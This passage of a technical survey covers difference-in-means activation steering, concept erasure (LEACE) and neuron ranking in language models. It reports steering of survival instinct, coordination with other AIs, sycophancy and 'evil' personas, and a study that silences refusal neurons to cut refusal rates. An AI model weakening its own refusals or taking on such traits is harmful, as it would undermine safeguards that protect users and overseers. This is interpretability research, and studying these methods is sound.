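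They then broke the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Removing the 16 features best aligned with the truth direction changed 6.1% of answers, compared with 0.8% for 16 random features. Selecting the 16 features by both alignment and how active they were raised this to 17.6%. The truth direction therefore helped find influential features, but a well-aligned feature that rarely fires can contribute little.

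Removing influential features did not make the model more honest either. One test removed features chosen for both their alignment with the direction and their estimated effect on the answer. Of the 90 answers that changed, 86 went from True to False, and accuracy fell. These results come from one model and mostly from one layer.

Tiwari and colleagues decided against logistic regression for this analysis because its largest weights depended too much on the strength of regularisation, which is an arbitrary setting. Changing it reduced the overlap between the top 30 features and those of the unregularised probe to as little as 7%, while training accuracy stayed at 98% or more.

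### Why δ is a safe direction to push

In a blog post for the research group EleutherAI, Nora Belrose gives a theoretical reason to steer with the difference in means. Suppose we want to strengthen a concept in a model, but we don't know exactly which version of the concept the model uses, and our labels may be partly wrong. Belrose assumes that a linear predictor $\eta(x) = \beta\cdot x + \alpha$ captures the model's version. We don't know $\beta$, but we assume that the predictor has a lower average error, or loss, on our labels than any constant guess. Belrose calls such a predictor admissible. The loss must be convex and must not penalise a higher score on a positive example or a lower score on a negative one. The usual losses for training classifiers meet these conditions.

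The first theorem is that every admissible predictor has $\beta\cdot\delta > 0$. To prove it, suppose that $\beta\cdot\delta \le 0$, so that the positive examples score no higher on average than the negative ones. If the loss is convex, replacing each example's score with the average for its set cannot increase the expected loss, by Jensen's inequality. Replacing both averages with the overall average then raises the positive examples' scores or leaves them the same, and lowers the negative examples' scores or leaves them the same, so the loss again cannot increase. Every example now has the same score, so the original predictor was no better than a constant.

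The second theorem is the converse. Any $\beta$ with $\beta\cdot\delta > 0$ becomes admissible with a suitable positive scale and offset. Suppose we add a small positive multiple $c$ of $\beta\cdot x$ to the best constant guess. Because the constant is already the best one, a small change in the offset doesn't affect the loss to first order, and the loss changes by about $-kc\,(\beta\cdot\delta)$ for some positive number $k$. This is negative, so the new predictor beats the constant.

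A step along a unit vector $u$ changes the predictor's score by $u\cdot\beta$ per unit of length. In the third theorem, Belrose proves that $u=\delta/\lVert\delta\rVert$ gives the largest worst-case increase over all admissible predictors. Any other $u$ either points opposite to $\delta$ or has a component along some vector $v$ orthogonal to $\delta$. Adding a multiple of $v$ to $\beta$ leaves $\beta\cdot\delta$ unchanged, so with suitable scaling the predictor is still admissible. But a large enough multiple of the right sign makes $u\cdot\beta$ negative, so the step lowers the score it was supposed to raise.

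The theorem determines only the sign of the total change in score from adding $\delta$, not what any single neuron contributes. Suppose $\delta = (2, 1)$, so the sets differ more in the first coordinate. The vector $\beta = (-1, 7)$ satisfies the condition, since $\beta\cdot\delta = -2 + 7 = 5$, but raising only the first coordinate would lower its score. Adding $\delta$ raises the score by 5, while adding Fisher's vector $(2, -1)$ would lower it by 9.

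It also gives no useful information about the size of the change. If $\beta = (1, -1.9)$, adding all of $\delta$ raises the score by only 0.1. If we knew $\beta$, pushing along it would be better. For $\beta = (2, -1)$, a step of length 1 raises the score by 2.24 along $\beta$ and by 1.34 along $\delta$.

In some models, researchers can estimate the equivalent of $\beta$ from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations. Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Moved My Z Boson?* with a small model that generates particle collisions. A direction built from gradients shifted the mass of the Z boson by close to the predicted amount, though it also broadened the mass peak. Adding a difference in means, or a probe's weights, changed the collisions in ways that had no clear physical meaning. The researchers had intended those two vectors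 to change how many Z bosons appeared, not their mass, so the comparison is not quite even.

Belrose's guarantee covers every admissible predictor, including predictors of unwanted properties that differ between the sets, such as topic. This breadth lets the method work even when the labels are imperfect, but pushing along $\delta$ can also strengthen those unwanted properties.

The guarantee also holds only for the exact $\delta$. A direction estimated from a limited sample will be slightly off, so some admissible predictors will move the wrong way, though only those whose $\beta$ is nearly perpendicular to $\delta$. The assumption that the predictor is linear is a more serious limit, because the later layers of a transformer are nonlinear. A push that strengthens the concept by a linear measure may therefore have a different effect on the text.

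Rescaling the coordinates doesn't change the effect of adding $\delta$, but it does change other results that depend on $\delta$. If we multiply the second coordinate by 10, $\delta$ changes from (2, 1) to (2, 10), and adding it is the same intervention as before. But its largest entry is now the second, and a step of length 1 along it is a different-sized intervention. The scores $\delta\cdot x$ also change, while the scores from Fisher's discriminant stay the same.

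### Erasing a concept

The same reasoning shows that linearly erasing a yes-or-no concept from activations means making the averages of the two sets equal. If they are equal, then $\delta = 0$, so no $\beta$ can satisfy $\beta\cdot\delta > 0$ and no linear predictor beats a constant. Equality is also necessary because, by the second theorem, some linear predictor beats a constant whenever the averages differ.

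The simplest way is to remove each activation's component along $\delta$. *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and others, derives a method that changes the activations less. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes it as the eraser with the smallest expected squared change among all affine ones, meaning those that apply a fixed matrix and add a constant vector. For a yes-or-no concept, the LEACE formula simplifies to

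$$x' = x - \frac{(\Sigma_x^{-1}\delta)\cdot(x-\mu)}{\delta\cdot\Sigma_x^{-1}\delta}\;\delta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma_x$ are the average and the covariance of both sets together. The fraction uses Fisher's discriminant to estimate how much of the concept is present, since using the overall covariance does not change the discriminant's direction. The method then subtracts that amount of $\delta$. So LEACE uses the classifier's weights to read the concept and the difference in means to remove it.

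In the two-coordinate example with equally large sets, removing the component along $\delta$ moves activations by an average squared distance of 2.89. LEACE lowers this to 2.25. A second post from EleutherAI proves that if the label of every example is available, the best edit is to subtract half of $\delta$ from each positive example and add half of it to each negative one, which lowers the average to 1.25.

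Because this last method's edit depends on the label, it can add information about the label that a nonlinear classifier can find. In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data were often better at recovering the concept than networks trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE does not use the label of the example it edits, so it cannot add information about that label, but it can leave existing nonlinear information in place.

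*Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that even a linear score may still be useful once the averages are equal. Suppose every positive example scores 0, three quarters of the negative examples score −1, and the other quarter score 3. Both sets average 0, so the score cannot beat a constant prediction under the losses Belrose considers. But a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one 75% of the time.

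## Steering a model with the direction, and when steering fails

Most researchers who compute δ want to change what a model does. Steering takes little compute and works well for some behaviours, but it has little effect on others. Strong steering also makes the model write worse.

### Adding δ and removing it

To steer towards a behaviour, researchers choose a layer and replace the residual stream there with

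$$h' = h + \alpha\delta,$$

usually at every token position after the prompt. The steering strength α sets the size of the push, and a negative α pushes away from the behaviour.

To remove the component along δ, they use

$$h' = h - \frac{\delta\cdot h}{\delta\cdot\delta}\,\delta,$$

which makes $\delta\cdot h'$ zero. This version has no strength to choose. Later blocks can write the component back into the stream, though, so keeping it out means repeating the removal after each block.

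In the earlier example, δ = (2, −1, 2). For an activation $h$ = (2, 1, 5), $\delta\cdot h$ = 13. Adding αδ to $h$ gives (4, 0, 7) for α = 1 and (0, 2, 3) for α = −1. Removing the component of $h$ along δ gives about (−0.89, 2.44, 2.11).

Addition moves every activation by the same amount, including those that already show the behaviour strongly. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) regards this as a major limitation, because the same α can then produce different amounts of the behaviour in different contexts. Removal adapts to each activation, but zero may be an unnatural level. In the example, $\delta\cdot h$ averages 19 for the positive texts and 10 for the negative ones, so setting it to zero goes well past the typical negative text. We can instead bring each activation to the negative average $\mu_-$:

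$$h' = h - \frac{\delta\cdot(h-\mu_-)}{\delta\cdot\delta}\,\delta.$$

This turns (2, 1, 5) into about (1.33, 1.33, 4.33), whose dot product with δ is 10. If we then add αδ, every input has the same dot product with δ.

Values of α from different papers are hard to compare because some researchers keep δ at its original length and others normalise it. If δ has length 1, α is the distance the activation moves, and a sensible value depends on the length of the model's activation vectors. No theory gives the best value, so researchers try several and keep the one that works best.

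### Contrastive activation addition

The best-known version of the method comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They computed δ from the same kind of matched multiple-choice pairs as Braun used, and tested seven behaviours in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. To choose the layer, they steered at each one with α = 1 and α = −1 and measured the effect on 50 questions not used to compute δ. Steering worked best at layer 13 and its neighbours in the smaller model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one.

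The table gives results for six of the behaviours in the larger model at layer 13. Each number is the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. The system prompt was a written instruction to show that behaviour.

| Behaviour | δ subtracted | No steering | δ added | System prompt only | System prompt and δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
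| Accepting changes to itself | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Adding δ raised the probability for five of the six behaviours, and for four of them it had a larger effect than the system prompt. Combining δ with the system prompt raised the probability further, except for sycophancy, where the probability fell slightly whether the researchers added or subtracted δ.

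The sycophancy vector may have a larger effect than multiple-choice scores show. When someone suggested eating only dessert at every meal, the 7-billion-parameter model called it a great idea with α = 2 and advised a balanced diet with α = −2. The seventh behaviour was refusal, and several studies have found that steering along one such direction can strengthen or weaken it.

Steering had little effect on general knowledge, measured with ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in the MMLU benchmark. Larger values of the multiplier α did degrade free-text answers, so the researchers kept α within a limited range.

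### Inference-time intervention

An attention block consists of several heads, which work in parallel and each add their own output to the stream. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered only some of these heads, with the aim of making LLaMA-7B more truthful. They first trained a linear probe on each head's activations to distinguish true answers from false ones. The best probe was 83.3% accurate, while many were no better than chance. They kept the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each one's activation $x$ to

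$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta,$$

where θ is the direction for that head, with length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it. Here α counts standard deviations. A sweep led them to 48 heads and α = 15.

They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. A model could avoid every falsehood by always replying "I have no comment", so the main score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. The unsteered model scored 30.5%. Shifting the heads in random directions gave 31.2%, shifting them along the probes' weights gave 34.8%, and shifting them along the difference in means gave 42.3%.

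This agrees with the results of Marks and Tegmark, and the comparison is fairer in one respect because Li and colleagues searched for the best α separately for each kind of direction. The advantage therefore can't come from a longer vector. However, the difference in means disturbed the model's ordinary predictions more than the probes' weights did.

They also varied where they intervened. Steering all the heads scored 35.4%, and steering individual coordinates chosen by the size of their probe weights, regardless of head, scored 39.2%. Steering individual coordinates made 55.3% of answers truthful, compared with 45.1% for steering selected whole heads, but it made the model much worse at predicting text. Loss on web text rose from 2.16 to 4.01, compared with a rise to 2.41 for selected whole heads.

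Prompting did better than steering in this study as well. With 5% of the questions available as examples, putting them in the prompt scored 49.5%, steering scored 43.5%, and doing both scored 51.4%. Steering helped more in two models finetuned to follow instructions, raising Alpaca from 32.5% to 65.1% and Vicuna from 51.5% to 74.0%. Vicuna reached 88.6% when answers were scored only for truthfulness, so part of the improvement came with fewer informative answers.

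The truth directions also raised accuracy on other question sets without any adjustment, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. Because the shift is the same for every input, it can be permanently added to the model's constant terms, so that steering requires no extra computation.

### Character traits and reasoning habits

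Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find a direction. A user supplies the name and description of a trait, and the system writes prompts that bring out the trait or its opposite. The persona vector is the difference in means between the two kinds of response. The researchers worked with Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Adding the "evil" vector made the model write about unethical acts, and adding the hallucination vector made it invent information.

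The vectors can also counteract the effects of bad training data. Finetuning on wrong answers to maths problems, for instance, made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate. Subtracting the vectors afterwards reversed these changes but lowered the model's MMLU score.

Adding the unwanted vector during finetuning worked better. The vector already supplies the shift that the data would otherwise teach, so training builds less of it into the weights. The researchers stop adding the vector once training ends. The method limited the change in character with little or no loss on MMLU. Persona vectors can also be combined. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes follow-up work that computed ten of them, one for each end of the five standard personality dimensions, and controlled several traits at once.

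Steering can also change how a model reasons. Venhoff and colleagues studied small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On 100 tasks, such models wrote 27.6 sentences on average, compared with 14.4 for ordinary models, and used more of them to backtrack, express uncertainty and test examples.

The researchers computed a vector for each habit from the model's reasoning on 500 tasks. To choose a layer, they used gradients to estimate how much adding the vector there would change the model's next-token predictions. They ignored the earliest layers, where the vectors mostly reflected particular words. For backtracking, they chose layer 12 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and layer 29 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. On 50 new tasks, adding a vector made its habit more frequent and subtracting it made the habit rarer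 in all three models they tested.

### AxBench and the comparison with prompting

In each of these studies, the researchers tested a few behaviours they had chosen themselves. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2, at two layers of each. The concepts came from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features, and each had 72 positive and 72 negative training examples. One test measured whether a method could detect a concept in new text. In the other, the steered model answered ordinary instructions, and another language model gave each response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

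The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f},$$

or zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. For each method and concept, the researchers tried 14 strengths on half of the instructions and tested the best one on the other half.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
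| LoReFT, which finetunes an edit to the activations | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA, which finetunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature whose label named the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
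| Sparse-autoencoder feature that best detected the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference in means was as good as any method at detection but far behind prompting and finetuning at steering. The lowest possible nonzero score for a response is 1, so its average steering score of 0.239 means that at least three quarters of the responses got a zero for at least one of concept, relevance and fluency. The linear probe detected concepts equally well but steered even worse, as expected from Belrose's theorems. Choosing the autoencoder feature that best detected the concept didn't improve steering either.

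The training data may have put the difference in means at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, while Gemma itself wrote the negative ones, in response to different instructions. Any difference in style between the two models therefore entered δ.

But this was probably not the main problem. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, rebuilt the training data as matched pairs, in which one model answered each instruction both with and without the concept. On the smaller Gemma model, adding δ then raised the concept rating by 0.31 and lowered fluency by 0.26. Prompting raised the concept rating by 0.96 and lowered fluency by 0.01. When the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, adding δ still raised the concept rating by 0.31 but lowered fluency by 0.58.

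Other researchers have improved on the original results for sparse autoencoders. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) selected features by their effect on the model's output and nearly tripled the steering score. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled the features using the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts and steered about as well as LoRA on several topics, though prompting still did better. They also found that the judging model sometimes gave a concept score of zero to text that was clearly about the concept, so AxBench may understate how well some methods work.

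By 2026, some steering methods had overtaken prompting on AxBench. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) introduced one that imitates a prompt's effect on the activations by learning a direction and varying the steering strength from token to token. Yang and colleagues confirmed that this method makes a model express concepts more strongly than prompting does. However, they also measured knowledge, mathematics, social bias and other aspects of model behavior, and every steering method they tested that produced more of the concept than prompting also did more damage overall.

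Prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions, so it may be more useful to compare δ with other methods that edit activations. Yang and colleagues found that, for the same amount of damage, methods that learn their edit by training generally steer more effectively than methods that compute it from averages.

### Why strong steering damages the text

As α grows, the steered behaviour typically becomes stronger and then weaker, while text quality falls throughout. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found this pattern when they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. Most traits peaked at low or moderate strengths. At the highest strengths, coherence and relevance approached zero, which left the text too incoherent to express a personality. A few behaviours, mostly related to formatting,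 benefited from stronger steering.

Averaged over all trials, steered responses scored 44 out of 100 for relevance and 49 for coherence, while prompted responses scored about 80 and 88. The averages seem to include steering strengths that no one would choose in practice, so they probably overstate how much careful steering reduces relevance and coherence.

The rescaling before each block is one likely cause of the damage. Suppose the added vector is at right angles to the activation and $r$ times as long. The sum is then $\sqrt{1+r^2}$ times as long as the original activation, so normalising it back to the standard length shrinks everything the model had computed by that factor. With $r = 1$ the original content keeps 71% of its size, and with $r = 3$ only 32%. The later layers receive a weak version of the question and a strong signal for the concept. This happens again at every token, and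 each badly chosen word becomes part of the text the model continues.

More training examples seem to help. For a "vegan" persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors from larger datasets could be applied more strongly before output quality collapsed. The reason may be that much of a vector computed from few examples is sampling error, which multiplying by α amplifies along with the signal.

### Which behaviours can be steered

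Steering can work well on average and still fail in many cases, sometimes by pushing individual answers the wrong way. Tan and colleagues, whose 2024 study Bas and Novak discuss, found that some behaviours resist steering at every layer and strength, and that for some the vector has the opposite of the intended effect.

How well steering works depends on the kind of behaviour. Bas and Novak compared steering a model with giving it a simple prompt, and scored how strongly the responses showed each trait on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering scored slightly higher for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 for prompting) and for misaligned behaviour such as deception (71.3 against 69.4). It scored far lower for social types such as pirates and athletes (67.1 against 88.7) and for public figures (51.4 against 89.1). They suggest that steering can strengthen a tendency but can't supply the facts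 needed to imitate a public figure such as Marie Curie.

Braun looked for a way to predict reliability from the training activations for the 36 behaviours mentioned earlier. The first predictor is how well the individual examples agree. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two activations in pair $i$, then

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_i\cdot\delta}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert},$$

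the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and their mean. The second predictor is how well δ separates the two sets. If $s$ is the standard deviation within each set along δ, a standard measure of this is

$$d' = \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{s}.$$

Steering was more reliable for behaviours that scored higher on either measure. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

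High agreement does not guarantee good separation, or vice versa. Suppose some questions shift both activations in a pair along δ by the same amount. This shift cancels within each pair, so agreement stays high, but it spreads out both sets and lowers $d'$. If instead every difference has a component of 3 along δ and a random component of 4 at right angles to it, agreement is only 3/5, or 0.6, even if δ separates the two sets perfectly.

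Braun also computed vectors from seven different styles of prompt. For any one behaviour, these vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but steered about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. So how well steering works seems to depend more on the behaviour than on which of these vectors we use.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) instead measures whether the model's own output layer can already decode the concept from the middle of the network. The test multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last, and counts how often the correct answer gets the highest logit. This technique, called the logit lens, needs no training.

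Billa built 24 sets of questions, each with two possible kinds of answer, and steered five models towards one answer by adding a difference in means. The best logit-lens accuracy at any layer predicted the largest steering effect, with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91. For continents, accuracy reached about 0.7 in one model, and steering could raise the target answer's probability by 0.77 in Llama 8B. For questions about whether a number is odd or even, accuracy stayed below 0.05 and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01. Accuracy in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model also predicted steering in the larger Llama 8B, with a correlation of 0.85.

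Billa distinguishes three situations. If a small neural network trained on the activations can't recover the answer, the model has not yet computed it at that layer, and no steering method should work. If the network can recover the answer but the logit lens can't, the activations contain the answer in a form the output layer doesn't read, and adding δ fails. If the logit lens succeeds, adding δ usually works. At layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, the trained network recovered more than 70% of the answers on five kinds of question while the logit lens recovered none, and steering there had no effect.

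This is because the final computation is roughly linear. Multiplying $h+\delta$ by the unembedding matrix gives approximately the logits for $h$ plus the logits for $\delta$. If $\delta$ alone gives the target word a higher logit than other words, adding it makes that word more likely.

Billa's questions have one-word answers, and both logit-lens accuracy and steering effects depend on how the model scores the same word, which limits what we can conclude from their correlation. Depth also explains part of the correlation across layers within a model, because both measures rise towards the output. Controlling for depth lowered that correlation from 0.78 to 0.51.

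The test is also less obviously relevant to traits such as survival instinct, which have no single answer word. Panickssery and colleagues steered these traits best at layer 13, less than halfway through the smaller model, which leaves many later layers to turn the added direction into words.

### Whether the findings conflict

Across Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours, the separation between positive and negative examples had a correlation of only −0.045 with how strongly the steered model showed the trait. This does not necessarily contradict Braun, because the two studies measured separation differently. Bas and Novak describe their measure in one place as the difference between the average activations, which would be $\lVert\delta\rVert$ with no adjustment for spread. Suppose one behaviour has a δ of length 10 and a spread of 20, and another has a δ of length 4 and a spread of 1. The first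 has the larger difference, but its $d'$ is 0.5, compared with 4 for the second.

Elsewhere they describe the measure as the difference in trait scores between the positive and negative texts. If so, it measures how strongly the prompts brought out the trait and has no direct bearing on Braun's result.

The two studies also measured different outcomes. Braun measured how steering changed the model's answers. Bas and Novak used the average trait score of the steered responses, which can be high because the model already shows the trait without steering. Their result is good evidence against choosing behaviours by the raw size of the difference in means, but it doesn't show that the geometry of the activations is uninformative.

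Braun's work is in more direct tension with that of Nguyen and colleagues, who chose layers using activations alone. They argue that agreement and separation both overlook how widely the differences are scattered, because agreement ignores the differences' lengths and separation ignores the pairing. They rescale each coordinate, then score a layer by the total length of the shortest network of lines connecting all the differences. This score favours layers where the differences are more scattered. They prove that when variation between examples increases and the averages stay fixed, their score rises while separation falls.

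In their tests, choosing a single layer by separation beat a random choice in only two of five models. In Qwen2.5-3B, it lowered the average probability of the desired answer from 64.3% without steering to 61.1%. Using their own score raised it to 64.9%, and a version of the score that ignores the lengths of the differences raised it to 71.8%. The second version's much better result is a problem for their argument, because they had criticized agreement partly for not accounting for length.

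Both results can be right, because Braun compared different behaviours at one layer, while Nguyen and colleagues compared different layers for the same behaviour. Separation may be useful for comparing behaviours but not for comparing layers. For instance, it can be high at a layer that encodes the answer letter in the prompt but doesn't yet link that letter to what the model will write.

Billa's measure concerns the other half of the problem. For a small α, the change in a behaviour score $M$ is approximately

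$$M(h+\alpha\delta) - M(h) \approx \alpha\, g\cdot\delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of $M$ with respect to the activation. Agreement and separation describe δ and the noise around it, but contain no information about $g$. The logit lens gives a rough idea of $g$ near the output. This is how Walsh and Barkett's direction could distinguish two concepts and yet barely affect the model's choices. A behaviour can fail to respond because δ is a poor summary of the examples, or because the later layers make little use of it, and a researcher who checks only the activations will miss the second kind of failure.

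## Ranking neurons by how much their activation differs

A steering vector can change a behaviour without showing which neurons produce it. To find those neurons, some researchers compute the same difference in means for each MLP neuron and keep the neurons with the largest differences. This takes little compute, and silencing the selected neurons has sometimes changed behaviour in the intended way. But the procedure always returns a list of the requested length, even if all the differences are due to chance.

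### From a vector to a list

The activation difference $\delta_j$ is neuron $j$'s average activation on the positive examples minus its average on the negative ones. Researchers compute $\delta_j$ for every neuron in every layer, sort the neurons by $|\delta_j|$ and keep the top $k$. They use the absolute value because a neuron that is less active on the positive examples may matter as much as one that is more active.

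If we write the activations of all the neurons as one long vector, the numbers $\delta_j$ are the entries of its difference-in-means direction. Keeping the top $k$ neurons means setting every other entry to zero. Suppose four neurons have δ = (0.3, −2.0, 0.1, 1.5). With $k = 2$, we keep the second and fourth neurons, and the vector becomes (0, −2.0, 0, 1.5). No other vector with two nonzero entries is closer to δ. However, this closeness is measured only in activations, and the ranking does not use the neurons' output weights.

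The discarded entries may account for most of the vector's squared length. If the entries of δ followed a normal distribution, the largest 0.1% would account for only 1.3% of it. In practice, the largest entries may account for more.

Researchers usually test a list of neurons by multiplying their activations by some number $m$. Setting $m = 0$ silences the neurons, and $m > 1$ amplifies them. Unlike adding a steering vector, this has no effect on a neuron whose activation is already zero.

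The method's main advantage is that it takes little computation. One forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) gives the activations of all the neurons, so 8 prompts a side need only 16 passes. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, count about 352,000 neurons in Llama 2 7B. Ablating them one at a time on the same 16 prompts would take more than 5 million passes. The ranking also needs no training and no gradients, which take extra memory and computation. Gradients do add useful information, though, and *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) recommends selecting neurons by both their activation and the prediction's sensitivity to it.

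### Other ways to score a difference

Raw differences favour neurons whose activations are large or vary a lot. Dividing by the standard deviation within the sets, $s_j$, corrects for this and gives a measure called Cohen's d:

$$d_j = \frac{\delta_j}{s_j}.$$

Suppose one neuron averages 10 on the positive set and 8 on the negative set, with a standard deviation of 10. Another averages 0.6 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first has the larger raw difference (2 compared with 0.5), but its $d$ is only 0.2, compared with 2.5 for the second. Dividing by the standard deviation matters most when neurons from different layers are ranked together, since typical activation sizes can vary between layers.

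A few extreme values can also dominate an average. If a neuron has an activation of 100 on one positive text in 50 and zero on everything else, $\delta_j$ is 2, even though the neuron is inactive on 98% of the positive texts. We can instead compare how often the neuron fires in each set:

$$f_j^+ - f_j^-,$$

where $f_j$ is the fraction of texts or tokens on which the activation exceeds some threshold, often zero. For this neuron the result is only 0.02. But firing frequency ignores strength, so a neuron that always fires, and fires twice as strongly on the positive texts, gets a score of zero.

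Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, use average precision, which depends only on the order of the activations. They sort the texts from the highest activation to the lowest and check whether the positive ones come first. At each positive text, the precision is the share of texts so far that are positive, and the score is the average of these:

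$$\text{AP}_j = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+} \text{precision at the rank of } x_i^+.$$

If the positive texts come first, second and fourth, the precisions are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the score is their average, 0.92. Rescaling the neuron's activations doesn't change the score, and an outlier counts no more than any other top-ranked text. Kojima and colleagues keep the neurons with the lowest scores as well as the highest, because a very low score means the neuron is reliably less active on the positive texts.

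With more than two classes, such as several languages, we may want neurons that respond to only one or two of them. Tang and colleagues measure the fraction of tokens in each language $k$ on which a neuron fires, and divide by the sum over languages to get shares $p_{j,k}$ that add up to 1. They then compute the entropy,

$$H_j = -\sum_k p_{j,k}\log p_{j,k},$$

and select the neurons with the lowest values. A neuron that fires on 60%, 10% and 10% of the tokens in three languages has an entropy of 0.74, compared with 1.10 for one that fires equally often in all three. But a neuron that fires on one token in a thousand in one language and never in the others has an entropy of zero, which would put it at the top of the list. To exclude such neurons, Tang and colleagues require a high firing rate in at least one language.

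The choice of score can change the list almost completely. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) ranked neurons in a vision-language model by how they responded to frightening, happy, sad and neutral scenes, using four scores: Cohen's d, a similar measure that compares each emotion with the whole dataset, a firing-frequency score and an entropy score. For any two scores, at most 3% of the neurons on either list were on both.

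Zhou combined the four rankings. Silencing the 256 neurons selected for fear lowered the model's recognition of fear by 12.9 percentage points and barely affected the other emotions. But silencing or amplifying them had no clear effect on the model's judgments of earthquake damage to buildings. Adding the residual-stream difference in means for fear, by contrast, raised the share of unsafe buildings the model identified from 27% to 76%. Neurons can evidently matter for the task used to find them but contribute little to a related effect in another task.

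### Contrastive neuron attribution

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, use the ranking in its simplest form. The three researchers, from the AI company Nous Research, call their method contrastive neuron attribution. Despite the name, it doesn't estimate any neuron's effect on the output. It computes $\delta_j$ from the activations at the last token of each prompt and selects

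$$C = \text{the } k \text{ neurons with the largest } |\delta_j|,$$

where $k$ is 0.1% of all the neurons in the model.

The researchers run a varied set of prompts and exclude any neuron whose activation is among the highest 0.1% on at least 80% of them. Such a neuron can have a large $\delta_j$ because its activations are generally large, and silencing it might disrupt all the text the model generates.

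Herring and colleagues applied the method to refusal in eight instruction-tuned models from the Llama and Qwen families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, and in the base models from which these were tuned. Silencing the selected neurons made all eight tuned models refuse less often, and in six the refusal rate fell by more than half. The method found neurons with comparable differences in the base models, but changing their activations affected the content of the text and not whether the model refused. They conclude that base models already distinguish the two kinds of request, and that fine-tuning turns this distinction into a mechanism for refusal.

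The base models are a clear example of a large activation difference without the expected effect. However, most of them rarely refused, so there was little refusal to remove. Amplifying the neurons is a better test, and it didn't make the base models refuse either, but the evidence is mainly sample outputs.

The study reports no comparison with randomly chosen neurons. Random sets of this size probably have little effect, so the ranking likely found some neurons relevant to refusal. But a successful test of the whole set doesn't show that each neuron contributes.

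Neurons selected for tasks other than refusal are also mostly in late layers. Herring and colleagues ranked neurons for naming capital cities and for making verbs agree with their subjects, as well as for refusal. In the two instruction-tuned models they examined, 87% to 100% of the top 200 neurons for each task were in the last quarter of the layers. Most of the neurons selected in the base models were also in late layers, but only 8.5% to 29% of the neurons in an instruction-tuned model's list were also in its base model's list. The researchers attribute this difference to fine-tuning, but some of it may be noise, since the lists came from only eight prompts on each side of the comparison.

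They also found that silencing neurons preserved text quality better than contrastive activation addition did at its highest strengths. MMLU scores, which measure general knowledge, stayed within one point of their original level. The text quality comparison is less convincing because the measure only detects repeated phrases and the two methods' strongest settings are not equivalent.

### Emotion-sensitive neurons

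A January 2026 study did compare its selected neurons with random ones. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, tested three models that take speech as input and name the speaker's emotion from a list of options. They recorded how often each neuron fired on clips that the model had classified correctly, and scored the neurons in four ways:

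- how often the neuron fires for the emotion,
- the entropy of its firing across emotions,
- how far its firing frequency for the emotion is from its average over all emotions,
- the gap between its highest firing frequency for any emotion and its second highest.

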